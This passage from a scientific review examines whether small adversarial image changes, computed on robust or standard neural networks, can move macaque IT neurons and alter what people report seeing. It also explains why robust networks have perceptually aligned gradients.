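The small image change that most affects a living neuron is hard to find because nobody can compute the gradient of the neuron's response. Guo and colleagues instead computed attacks on a surrogate network, which they improved over six days. They started with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to be robust to L2 changes of up to 2, and added 21 outputs with random weights, one for each neural site. Each day, they used projected gradient descent to find one change that should raise a site's response and another that should lower it, and kept the one with the larger predicted effect.

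The monkey then held its gaze on a point while original and altered photographs appeared in random order for 100 milliseconds each, over about five hours. An altered photograph and its original appeared 25 minutes apart on average, so the neurons are unlikely to have adapted to a repeated image. After each session, the researchers retrained the whole surrogate on the responses to both kinds of photograph. The next day, they used the improved version to alter new photographs.

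Attacks on a standard ResNet-50 moved its units by more than ten times their normal standard deviation on average. Image changes of the same size moved the IT sites about a tenth as far. But units in two robust networks, both trained to withstand L2 changes of up to 3, moved slightly less than the IT sites. Responses at all 21 sites moved further as the allowed image change grew from 1 to 10, so a few unusual neurons cannot explain this result.

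The comparison probably understates how sensitive the neurons are. For each network unit, the researchers ran 100 white-box attacks from different random starts and kept the strongest. For the neurons, they had only the surrogate's approximate gradients, so their figure is a lower bound. Their way of handling noise also lowers the figure. Because a neuron's responses vary, averaging the absolute differences would show an effect even where there was none. The researchers instead counted a difference as positive if it went in the direction the surrogate had predicted and negative if it went the other way. Random differences then cancel out, but every wrong prediction reduces the figure.

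At the smallest budget, an L2 change of 1, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth, as the surrogate's training data grew from 20,000 responses to about 100,000. If the researchers had stopped after the second day, they would have overestimated the neurons' robustness. Random noise and blending in another photograph had much smaller effects, which is why neuroscientists had long underestimated the sensitivity of IT neurons. The access view predicts this kind of growth as attacks improve, but its prediction is about what people see, and this result covers only neurons in a single monkey.

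### What a neuron prefers

Neuroscientists have long described IT neurons by what excites them most, such as faces or hands. Guo and colleagues identified which of the 1,000 ImageNet categories each recording site preferred most and least, then altered photographs from non-preferred categories to raise the site's response. Across 17 sites, an average L2 change of 4.0 (standard deviation 1.6) raised the response to the level of the preferred category. At their example site, which responded weakly to dogs, a change of 2.5 to a photograph of a dog was enough. With a change of 10, the sites fired at an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered photographs from their preferred categories. The altered photographs usually did not look like those categories.

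An L2 change of 4.0 is close to 3.9, the most that the crocodile conjecture allows on a photograph of this size, although an L2 attack can change some pixels by more than the conjecture allows. A site's response can therefore switch from a level typical of its least preferred pictures to one typical of its most preferred at about the size of change where Wichmann and Geirhos expect people to still see bananas. This result and their expectation could both be true, because no single neuron determines what an animal sees.

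### Moving several sites at once

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, attempted something harder. They chose a pattern of change across about ten IT sites and tried to produce it while disturbing the sites' activity as little as possible in any other way. The responses of n sites to a photograph can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, with distances measured in standard deviations of the normal responses. An altered photograph moves the point by some vector Δ. If the unit vector û stands for the chosen pattern, then

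$$\text{intended shift} = \Delta\cdot\hat{u}, \qquad \text{side effect} = \frac{\|\Delta - (\Delta\cdot\hat{u})\,\hat{u}\|_2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The team ran six experiments in three monkeys. In each, they recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs on the first day and fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses overnight. On the second day, they showed the monkey altered versions of new photographs. About four standard deviations cover nearly the whole normal range of a site's responses. One experiment tried to excite a single site out of seven. The average increases for three targets were 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations, and the other sites' responses typically changed very little. Four experiments used patterns that involved several sites at once, and typically shifted responses by 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction. A sixth experiment, which imitated a series of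 glances around a scene, produced shifts of similar size.

In the four experiments with patterns, the intended shift was 2.6 times the side effect for single photographs and 4.9 times after averaging over photographs. These ratios overstate the precision, because the side-effect score is a typical value for one direction. With ten sites there are nine other directions, and the combined unwanted movement on a single photograph is about 3.1 standard deviations, slightly more than the intended shift. The direction of this unwanted movement varies between photographs, so a brain area that averages over several glances would receive a cleaner signal.

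The typical shift of 2.7 may also overstate what an attacker could do in an arbitrary direction, because in three of the four experiments, eight of the ten patterns were the ones the model had rated easiest to produce. The method limited the predicted side effects rather than the size of the image change, so its results cannot be matched to the budgets that Guo and colleagues used. Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but they based this on their own visual impression rather than a test.

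However, a better surrogate might move the neurons considerably more, because the model consistently predicted larger shifts than the monkeys' neurons produced. To find out how much of this gap came from fitting the surrogate, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced the monkey with units from the same network they used as the surrogate. Even with as many training images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unwanted movement was only a fifth of what the surrogate predicted. An attacker who had guessed the brain's design perfectly could therefore still lose much of the attack's precision while fitting the last few weights.

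### Good predictors can be poor attackers

Both teams used robust networks as surrogates, which seems to matter a great deal. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one to responses from face-selective regions of IT cortex. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from versions that should suppress a site's firing to versions that should increase it. Across five sites, the correlation between intended and measured responses averaged 0.86 with the robust model and 0.47 with the standard one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31.

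The team also made images on which the two models disagreed (Wang, 2025, *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*). Sites responded as the robust model predicted, both when it predicted suppression and the standard model predicted excitation, and when the predictions were reversed. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports a larger version of the experiment with five macaques, three visual areas and ten networks. Most of the networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well, but robust versions of ResNet and of a vision transformer steered the neurons most reliably.

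Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. A model of this kind predicts a response as a weighted sum of image features, w · x. Ordinary photographs vary a lot in some features and very little in others, especially those that capture very fine detail. If a feature hardly varies, a badly wrong weight on it barely affects the predictions, so fitting does little to correct it. But an attacker changes the image in the direction of the weights, so the wrong weight has its full effect.

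A model can predict a neuron's responses well and still produce weak attacks on it. Suppose a neuron responds only to contours, with a weight of 1, and ignores fine texture. Across ordinary photographs, contours have a variance of 1 and texture a variance of 0.01. A model that correctly gives contours a weight of 1 but mistakenly gives texture a weight of 3 still makes predictions that correlate at 0.96 with the neuron's responses. But an attack based on that model mostly changes texture. For each unit of image change along the model's weights, the model predicts an increase of 3.2, while the neuron's response rises by only 0.32, a tenth as much.

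The same theory explains why, as the group also found, some models that steer neurons badly can still predict which of another model's images will steer them. Those images vary in the ways ordinary photographs do, and the models' weights are right for that kind of variation.

Standard networks also differ in which image changes affect them most. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) fitted networks to brain scans of four people. An image change of L2 size 5 computed on one standard model strongly altered that model's predictions but had little effect on the others, even though all predicted the scans well. At most a few of these models can therefore correctly predict which changes affect a brain most. Changes computed on robust models transferred better, especially to other robust models. This does not show that brains are sensitive to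 the same changes, and the study included no new recordings to test that.

When an attack computed on a standard network fails on a brain, the most likely reason is that the network is a poor surrogate, so the failure is weak evidence about the brain. Robust surrogates may also miss some effective attacks, because their training could have taught them to ignore small changes that affect a brain. Guo and colleagues partly avoided this problem by retraining their surrogate on the monkey's responses to altered photographs, and their attacks improved as they did.

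### From neurons to perception

Neither Guo's team nor Gaziv's tested whether the monkeys saw anything different, but Guo's team did test whether people could detect the changes. Fifty people saw two photographs in quick succession, for 100 milliseconds each, and reported whether they were completely identical. With an L2 change of 1, which was enough to affect the monkey's neurons, people were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The two results are not quite comparable, because the researchers averaged the neural effect over hundreds of photographs, while each person judged one pair at a time.

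Guo and colleagues call it an apparent paradox that primate vision seems so robust when its neurons are so sensitive. They suggest that recognition may not be robust, or that some unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the population of IT neurons or in a later area that receives their output. Gaziv and colleagues suggest something similar to the second explanation, that many different states of IT cortex may correspond to the same percept.

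Activity in high-level visual cortex influences the choices monkeys make about what they see. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that electrical stimulation, at sites chosen with the help of a model, changed two macaques' choices in a recognition task. But a current that excites a patch of tissue is a much cruder disturbance than a slightly altered photograph, so these experiments cannot show whether the neural effects of small image changes also alter a monkey's choices.

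The case for correction rests on numbers. If a later area averages 100 neurons and an attack moves one of them by four standard deviations without affecting the rest, the average moves by only 0.04. An attacker who knows this will aim at the average instead of at one neuron. Let the later area compute a weighted sum of responses with weights a_i, and let g_i be the gradient of neuron i's response with respect to the pixels. For small changes, the normalised sensitivity of the sum is approximately

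$$\tilde{s}(\epsilon) \approx \frac{\epsilon\,\big\|\sum_i a_i\, g_i\big\|_2}{\mathrm{SD}\big(\sum_i a_i r_i\big)}$$

The numerator depends on whether the same image changes move all the neurons, and the denominator depends on whether the neurons' responses rise and fall together when the animal looks at ordinary photographs. The extreme cases for 100 equally sensitive neurons with equal weights are below, with the sensitivity of a single neuron set to 1.

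| | Responses to ordinary photographs rise and fall together | Responses to ordinary photographs are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron is sensitive to different image changes | 0.1 | 1 |
| All neurons are sensitive to the same image changes | 1 | 10 |

Reading from many neurons protects an animal only if the neurons share information about the object but are vulnerable to different image changes. If they are vulnerable to the same changes and share little information about the object, an attack on the whole population does more damage than an attack on any one neuron. Unequal weights can also increase the damage. When a readout subtracts one neuron's response from that of a similar neuron, most of the useful signal cancels, and a small difference in how the two react to an attack can dominate what is left.

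In their single-site experiment, Gaziv and colleagues could excite one IT site while leaving six others almost unaffected. This suggests that IT sites are mostly sensitive to different image changes, which points to the upper row of the table. But seven sites are a tiny sample of roughly 10 million IT neurons, and the researchers had favoured sites whose responses were not strongly correlated.

Robust networks provide a rough comparison, because their units are about as sensitive as IT sites. Reznik and colleagues report that an attack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 lowered the accuracy of their four robust networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 71–80 per cent to 42–62 per cent. The attack made the networks misclassify between 22 and 41 per cent of the photographs they would otherwise have got right. Researchers don't know whether the brain reads IT neurons as a network reads its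 last layer, but if it did, people might be wrong about a similar share of photographs after changes they would hardly notice.

### Altered faces

*Adversarial images for the primate brain* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing neurons, a readout and behaviour together. The team fitted a surrogate model to 22 face-selective IT neurons in one monkey, then altered photographs of human faces until the model predicted the responses those neurons give to monkey faces. A computer classifier that read the recorded neurons mistook 32 to 38 per cent of the most heavily altered human faces for monkey faces, depending on the animal. Two other monkeys, which sorted the pictures on a touchscreen after looking for a full second, made the same mistake on 56 and 46 per cent of them, and people did so on 24 per cent. The experiment thus gave no sign that the monkeys' brains corrected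 errors that the classifier made. After one monkey was rewarded for a month for sorting altered faces correctly, its error rate on new ones fell from 48 to 10 per cent.

The largest change in the first paper was equivalent to an L2 change of about 15. The revised paper, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), reports less success with larger changes, which is a reason for caution about the earlier figures. At an L2 change of 43, the best method for making human faces look like monkey faces fooled the neural classifier on 21 per cent of images. That method used a network that had learned to translate between the two kinds of face, without any neural recordings. The surrogate reached 19 per cent. Blending in the closest monkey face reached 10 per cent, or 16 per cent when the researchers first adjusted that face's position and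 proportions to fit the human one. Attacks computed on a group of 14 standard networks had essentially no effect on the monkeys' neurons or on people.

In the revised results, a change about ten times as large as the one that made single sites respond as if to their favourite pictures carried the population across the boundary for only one face in five. This seems to favour the idea that a population corrects errors, but a stronger attack might have done much better. The surrogate was built on a standard network, explained only about 40 per cent of the variation in the neurons' responses and was not trained on altered images. The revised paper also reports that models fitted to unaltered pictures failed to predict responses to altered ones.

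### An experiment that could decide

Guo and colleagues propose repeating their loop with behaviour in place of neurons. They would compute an attack, collect the subject's answers, retrain the surrogate and attack again. To learn where any correction happens, experimenters would need to record neurons at the same time. They could train monkeys to sort photographs into two categories, then fit a robust surrogate to both the animals' choices and the recordings from several hundred IT sites. They could use the recordings to find the direction of population activity that best predicts a choice. They would then compare photographs altered to push the population along that direction with photographs altered to push it equally far in a direction unrelated to the choice, all within the same L2 budget.

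If an image change with an L2 size of about 4 pushed the population toward the wrong category and changed the monkeys' choices, that would strongly support the access view. If the population moved as intended but the choices stayed the same, either a later area corrects the error or the experimenters misidentified the direction of population activity that the brain uses to judge category. They could check the second possibility by stimulating the same sites electrically. If days of retraining produced attacks that moved single sites easily but could not push the population toward the wrong category, the protection would lie in IT cortex itself, and the absence view could be right even though individual neurons are so easy to move.

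## Can small image changes alter what people report seeing?

Small image changes can strongly affect neurons in a monkey's IT cortex, but the absence view and the access view disagree about whether such changes can alter what people see. Experimenters can test this by showing people altered photographs and asking what is in them. So far these tests have used transfer attacks from networks, and the results depend heavily on which networks the experimenters use.

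Attacks computed on a single standard network have had little or no effect. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples*, altered 48 pictures of faces and objects until a standard network labelled every one a gibbon. Fourteen people in a brain scanner saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and pressed a button when two in a row were both animate or both inanimate. They were right 97.5 per cent of the time with the original pictures, and 97.7 and 96.6 per cent with two kinds of attack, even though the attacks could change a pixel value by up to 48 on a scale from 0 to 255. But this test would have missed many successful attacks, because half the pictures showed human or animal faces, and someone who saw a gibbon instead of a face would still have given the right answer.

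### Hurried viewers

Elsayed and colleagues made the task harder so that smaller effects would show. They computed each change on ten networks at once, because a change that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the networks' input toward the edges, as the eye does. The L-infinity budget was 32/255, or about 0.125. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed immediately by flashing high-contrast patterns, and chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. For comparison, they also saw photographs with the same change added upside down, which preserves its size and texture but breaks its match with the picture. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the increase in errors over this control at 4 to 9 percentage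 points. In another condition, with a budget of 40/255, neither answer was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered toward "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the attacker's category more often than chance for all three pairs of categories.

The effect varied. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people did worse on the attacked pictures than on the upside-down controls, compared with about half expected by chance. In the condition with no right answer, the bias was clear among quick responses but not among the slowest third.

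Wichmann and Geirhos object that this experiment studied people under extreme conditions. Viewers were right only about 75 per cent of the time to begin with, the categories in each pair were closely related, and the pictures extended well beyond the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest. The budget was also more than 12 times the one in the crocodile conjecture. But brief viewing is probably not the whole explanation. Veerabadran's team gave about 50 other people unlimited time with the cats and dogs, and these viewers were wrong on 13.5 per cent of attacked pictures and 8.9 per cent of controls. The team warns that changes this large may simply have hidden the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog.

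### Two versions of one picture

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues set no time limit and used budgets of 2 to 16 steps out of 255. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given category. Because the photograph's obvious content was the same in both versions, even a very weak influence could affect the choice. In one experiment, with 389 people, the photograph belonged to neither of the categories tested. For example, one version of an omelette might be altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and people chose which looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. They chose the version the networks predicted about 56 per cent of the time across all budgets, and 52 per cent of the time at the smallest budget. At that budget, a network not used to compute the changes chose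 the predicted version 85 per cent of the time. Two other experiments, one of which used the same change mirrored left to right as a control, found average rates of about 54 and 56 per cent.

The omelette experiment is the most convincing of the three because people's answers about the same pair of images depended on the question. If one version had merely looked sharper or more damaged, people would have had no reason to choose it for "cat" and reject it for "truck".

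The smallest budget, 2/255 or about 0.008, is within the 0.01 that the crocodile conjecture allows, so changes that small can influence human judgements, at least when people compare two versions directly. But the conjecture concerns what people report seeing, and people can choose the more cat-like omelette without seeing a cat. They made relatively few errors when the researchers asked them to classify single pictures with changes of up to 16/255. Some participants may also have tried to guess what a computer would say, since they knew the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's. Wichmann and Geirhos make a similar point about an earlier experiment by other researchers, arguing that being able to anticipate a network's answer is very different from being fooled by the same picture.

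A standard model of such choices gives a rough idea of how weak a 52 per cent preference is. Suppose each version gives an impression of cat-likeness that varies randomly from one look to the next, with a standard deviation of 1, and the viewer picks the version with the stronger impression. If the attack separates the two averages by d, the viewer picks the predicted version with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

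where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 0.52 corresponds to a d of about 0.07. Now take someone who calls a photograph bananas 99 per cent of the time when the only other choice is crocodile. If an attack moved her evidence by 0.07 standard deviations, she would still say bananas 98.8 per cent of the time. An experimenter would need about 40,000 answers per condition to have a good chance of detecting the drop. The calculation assumes that comparing two pictures and naming one depend on the same evidence, which may not be true. Still, it shows that a reliable bias in comparisons is compatible with the conjecture, and that an ordinary naming task could easily miss it.

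### Changes computed on robust networks

Gaziv and colleagues produced much larger effects by computing the changes on robust networks. They used four versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. One had standard training, and the other three had adversarial training against L2 changes of up to 1, 3 or 10. They altered photographs at 14 L2 budgets, from 0.1 to 50.

The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each altered picture appeared at the centre of gaze for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards. People then chose among nine buttons labelled dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect, with no time limit. The researchers used easy trials with a blue circle or triangle to estimate how often each person answered carelessly, and corrected the results for this.

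In the untargeted experiment, changes computed on the standard network had almost no effect at L2 sizes up to 30. When the changes were computed on a network trained to resist changes of up to size 3, about 90 per cent of reports at size 30 named a different category from the original. Random guessing among the nine buttons would be wrong 89 per cent of the time, so people named the original category no more often than they would have by guessing.

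The targeted experiment makes it unlikely that the attack got this result simply by ruining the pictures. At the same budget, people chose the category the attacker had picked 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing. Changes made using the standard network again had no effect. Blending in a photograph from the target category also failed within this budget, and random noise of the same size leaves recognition largely intact.

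The smallest changes rarely led people to choose the target. For people to choose it more than 10 per cent of the time, the change had to reach 9 with the network trained against changes of up to 3, 11 with the one trained against changes of up to 10, and 47 with blending. The network trained against changes of up to 1 was much less effective than the other two robust networks.

The untargeted results changed little as viewing time increased from 100 to 800 milliseconds. This largely answers the objection that attacks on people work only in a brief glimpse, although nobody in this experiment could look at the picture for as long as they liked. A viewing time of 800 milliseconds allows much of the feedback within the visual system that Elsayed and colleagues had tried to cut short.

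The choice of categories remains a limitation because all nine were animals, although a dog and a crab differ much more than broccoli and cabbage do. Gaziv and colleagues also tried other starting images with a budget of 30. People chose the attacker's category 51 per cent of the time with photographs of the same nine categories from a different source, 55 per cent with arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70 per cent with random noise. The 60 per cent result is stronger evidence than the figure for noise, because people who saw noise had no correct button to press. The same would be true of any internet picture that showed none of the nine animals. The method also worked, though less well on average, with nine new target categories from another set of animal pictures.

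Two differences in method may explain why Veerabadran and colleagues, unlike Gaziv and colleagues, influenced people with changes computed on standard networks. Veerabadran and colleagues combined six networks and chose changes that still worked when the picture was rotated, shifted or resized, whereas Gaziv and colleagues used one network at a time. Veerabadran and colleagues also asked people to compare two versions of a picture, which can reveal an influence far too weak to change which of nine categories a person names, the measure Gaziv and colleagues used.

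### Are people twice as robust as the network?

Gaziv and colleagues also asked whether people were as easy to mislead as the robust network. For a fair comparison, they tested the changes on a second copy of the network, with the same design and training but different random starting weights. The changes typically had to be about twice as large to produce the same share of errors in people as in this copy.

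This does not necessarily mean that people are twice as robust, because the second copy was far more similar to the first than a human brain is, so the changes should transfer to it better. An attack designed for people might work with smaller changes and close or even reverse the gap.

The researchers also pooled answers from at least two people for each image, so they could have missed weaknesses peculiar to one person. They leave open whether a small change can turn every photograph toward every target category. The 60 per cent success rate suggests that, at a budget of 30, a typical photograph can be turned toward many targets, but perhaps not all.

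*L-WISE* (2024) builds on this work with changes that help people instead of misleading them. The method alters a photograph to raise a network's score for the correct category, which also makes the category easier for people to recognise. Some changes seem to emphasise what is already in the picture, but one added what looks like another antelope.

### Tiny pictures

People also make mistakes on small pictures altered to fool a robust network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* used 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Attacks fooled the paper's best network on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three people classified those images, and their accuracy was about 25 per cent lower than on the originals. The researchers judged that 727 images no longer fit their labels. On 39 per cent of these, at least two of the three people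 gave the same wrong answer as the network. These shared errors make up nearly 3 per cent of the whole test set, even though the attack was aimed only at the network.

The budget of 8/255 is about three times the conjecture's 0.01, but this experiment is a much weaker test than the one by Gaziv and colleagues. All three participants were members of the research team. They classified the attacked images before the originals, so practice or memory may have made the originals easier. A 32 by 32 pixel image also contains so little detail that a small change can remove much of what identifies an object. Veerabadran and colleagues used images with 64 times as many pixels and twice the budget, and people still made few errors on single images, although those changes came from standard networks.

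### How close have the attacks come to the crocodile conjecture?

The table divides each experiment's budget by the conjecture's limit in the same norm, which is 0.01 for L-infinity and 3.9 for L2.

| Experiment | Budget | Multiple of the conjecture's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | L-infinity 0.008 | 0.8 | Chose the predicted version of a pair 52 per cent of the time |
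| *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* | L-infinity 0.031 | 3.1 | Accuracy about 25 per cent lower on tiny images that fooled the network |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest change | L-infinity 0.063 | 6.3 | Few errors on single pictures |
| Elsayed and colleagues | L-infinity 0.125 | 12.5 | 4 to 9 points more errors after a brief glimpse |
| Han and colleagues | L-infinity 0.19 | 19 | No measurable effect |
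| Gaziv and colleagues | L2 9 | 2.3 | Chose the attacker's category about 10 per cent of the time |
| Gaziv and colleagues | L2 30 | 7.7 | Chose the attacker's category 60 per cent of the time |

None of these experiments refutes the crocodile conjecture. The only change within its limit produced a slight preference between two pictures, and the attack that reliably controlled people's answers used nearly eight times the L2 change the conjecture allows. But Gaziv and colleagues showed that a common assumption, based largely on tests with random noise, is wrong: people's reports do not stay stable under every L2 change of up to 30. The assumption fails for changes computed on robust networks, whether we say those changes fool people or turn the photograph into a picture of something else.

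Gaziv and colleagues also tried an L-infinity limit, which would allow a more direct comparison with the conjecture. The images looked similarly convincing to them, but they report no human responses to those images.

Changes within the conjecture's budget are also hard to see, which is another reason to expect it to hold. If a change made people report a crocodile instead of bananas, they could tell the altered photograph from the original by that difference. A change that people cannot detect at all therefore cannot alter what they report under the same viewing conditions. McNeal and Ratan Murty found in a pilot test that people could not detect an L2 change of 5, slightly more than the conjecture allows. But they used changes designed to alter the predictions of brain models, and another equally small change might still make the bananas look like something else.

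No one appears to have published results from the banana test that Wichmann and Geirhos proposed. There also appears to be no independent replication from 2025 or 2026 of Gaziv and colleagues' main result, and no stronger attack on human observers that uses small changes to photographs.

Experimenters could run a simple, cheap version of the test by computing the change on several robust networks and showing the altered image of bananas once to each of 300 volunteers. If none of them chose crocodile, the true rate for that image would probably be below 1 per cent. But this would rule out only one image made with today's surrogate networks.

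Recent work suggests a better attack will need a surrogate trained on human answers. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more robust networks on their artificial images. On average, the networks agreed with individual people 67 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81 per cent. Networks with higher scores on a standard robustness test did not agree with people more often, so choosing the most robust network may not produce a stronger attack.

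Researchers can collect human answers on a large scale. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports 116,715 usable answers from 246 people who viewed images of digits on which networks were uncertain or disagreed. Those images were new, not slightly altered photographs, but experimenters could collect a similar number of answers to altered photographs and use them to retrain a robust surrogate for attacks on people. To refute the crocodile conjecture, the attacks would have to succeed about as often as those of Gaziv and colleagues with changes nearly eight times smaller. Retraining strengthened Guo and colleagues' attacks on one monkey's neurons within days, but nobody knows whether attacks on human reports would improve as quickly or how soon they would stop improving.

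## Why do attacks on robust networks look meaningful to people?

Gaziv and colleagues could make people report a chosen animal by altering photographs with changes computed on robust networks, but not with changes computed on a standard one. The way the altered photographs look may explain the difference. Following a standard network's gradient to raise its score for "dog" makes a photograph grainy but no more like a dog. The same procedure on a robust network adds recognisable parts of a dog.

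Researchers say that robust networks have perceptually aligned gradients. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) introduced the term. A network has them if changing an image to raise its score for a category adds features that people associate with that category. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) point out in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that no standard measure of this property exists, partly because there are countless ways to make a picture look more like a dog. They judge it by running a targeted attack that is allowed to change the image a lot and looking at the result.

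### From faint texture to visible outline

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the photographs themselves. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each photograph that an attacker can make within the budget ε:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. At each step, the algorithm attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

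An invented example with two features shows what this does to the gradient. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by a weighted sum of a fine texture, spread faintly over the whole picture, and an outline. The average cat and the average dog differ by an L2 distance of 0.5 in texture and 20 in outline. Within each category, the standard deviation is 0.1 for texture and 8 for outline. Texture is the better clue because it separates the two averages by 5 standard deviations, compared with only 2.5 for outline.

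The most accurate weighted sum gives each feature a weight equal to its gap divided by its variance, which is 50 for the texture and 0.31 for the outline. The gradient of a weighted sum is its weights, so the most effective change alters almost only the texture. A change of about 0.3 makes the classifier label a typical cat as a dog, and a person would not notice the change.

Training the classifier against changes of up to 3 reverses the order of importance, making the outline's weight about 12 times the texture's. A change of 3 can shift the texture by six times the difference in texture between cats and dogs, so a large weight on texture leads to mistakes on nearly every attacked image. The same change can shift the outline by only 15 per cent of the difference in outline. To make the retrained classifier call a typical cat a dog, the attacker needs a change of about 10, nearly all of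 it in the outline, where people can see it.

Real networks are more complicated than a sum of two features, but the same pressure acts on them. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple mathematical model of classification. In that model, attacks on the standard classifier use features that don't affect the true category, and attacks on the robust classifier use the feature most closely tied to the category.

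### The first pictures

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to the effect. The researchers displayed the gradient of the loss as a picture, with one value for each pixel. For standard networks the picture looked like noise, while for adversarially trained ones it followed edges and other features that matter to people. They then ran attacks with budgets far larger than those used in training. For photographs from the nine animal groups that Gaziv and colleagues later used, the L2 limit was 1 in training and as high as 40 in the displayed attacks. The attacked images often looked like examples of another category when the network was robust, and like noisy versions of the original when it was standard.

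Their explanation was that people ignore small changes to pixels, so a network that learns to ignore them too must become more like human vision. This assumes that people ignore all such changes, which the access view denies. The mechanism in the cat and dog example assumes only that people can see the features that are too large for the attacker to reverse.

The evidence at this stage was also thin. Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments exploratory, and the 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* noted that claims that robust networks are human-like rested mostly on looking at pictures. It called for tests with human subjects, which Gaziv and colleagues later ran.

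### Does robustness cause the alignment?

Adversarial training might have produced the effect through some quirk of its own. Kaur and colleagues tested this with randomized smoothing, which makes a network robust without attacking it. A smoothed network averages its scores over many noisy copies of an image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

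Researchers trained a ResNet-50 on noisy photographs, smoothed it with σ = 0.5 and ran targeted attacks with an L2 budget of 40. The attacked images showed features of the target category, much as they do with adversarial training. With σ = 1 the attack tended to produce a single coherent object, and with σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object around the picture. When the researchers synthesised whole images at σ = 0.5, a solar dish appeared as several overlapping dishes.

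The cat and dog example behaves similarly. Noise makes the texture a much less reliable clue but hardly affects the outline. Without noise, the best weight on the texture is 160 times the weight on the outline. Training on noisy images lowers the ratio to about 22 at σ = 0.25, 6 at σ = 0.5 and 1.6 at σ = 1.

Engineers can also make a network robust by limiting how fast its output can change as its input changes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the gradients of networks built this way point toward the nearest real example of another category. Alignment therefore seems to accompany robustness whichever method engineers use.

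Ganz and colleagues asked whether the reverse also holds, that is, whether giving a network meaningful gradients makes it robust. They trained networks only on unaltered images, but added a penalty whenever the gradient for a category pointed in a different direction from a chosen target gradient. The best target gradients came from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 got every image wrong under attack with an L2 budget of 0.5. The one trained for aligned gradients got 55.4 per cent right, compared with 60.8 per cent for adversarial training. When they doubled the budget to 1, which was not used in training either network, the one trained for aligned gradients did better, with 30.4 per cent right compared with 18.8 per cent for adversarial training.

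They also tried a much cruder target, in which the gradient for each category pointed toward one arbitrary photograph from it. ResNet-18 still got 46.6 per cent right under attack. It is hard to tell from one photograph how people recognise a dog, so much of this robustness may have come from giving the gradient any large-scale structure. But a vision transformer got only 15.5 per cent right with the crude target, compared with 61.0 per cent with the diffusion model, so the quality of the target can matter a great deal.

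### Staying close to real photographs

If robustness leads to alignment and alignment leads to robustness, the two may share a cause. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) look for that cause in how photographs are distributed among all possible images. Nearly every random setting of 150,528 pixel values looks like static. Photographs occupy a thin, curved surface in the space of possible images, called the data manifold. A small step along this surface leads to another plausible photograph, perhaps with a slightly longer muzzle, while a step off it adds something that photographs do not contain.

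Srinivas and colleagues prove that a network is insensitive to steps off the surface exactly when its gradient lies along the surface. For very small random noise u, with u_off the part that points off the surface,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} = \frac{\|\nabla f-\nabla^{\text{on}} f\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f\|_2^2}$$

where ∇^on f is the part of the gradient along the surface. This is close to a restatement, since the gradient is by definition a record of what the network is sensitive to. The harder question is why robust training should reduce sensitivity off the surface in particular, when it penalises sensitivity in every direction equally.

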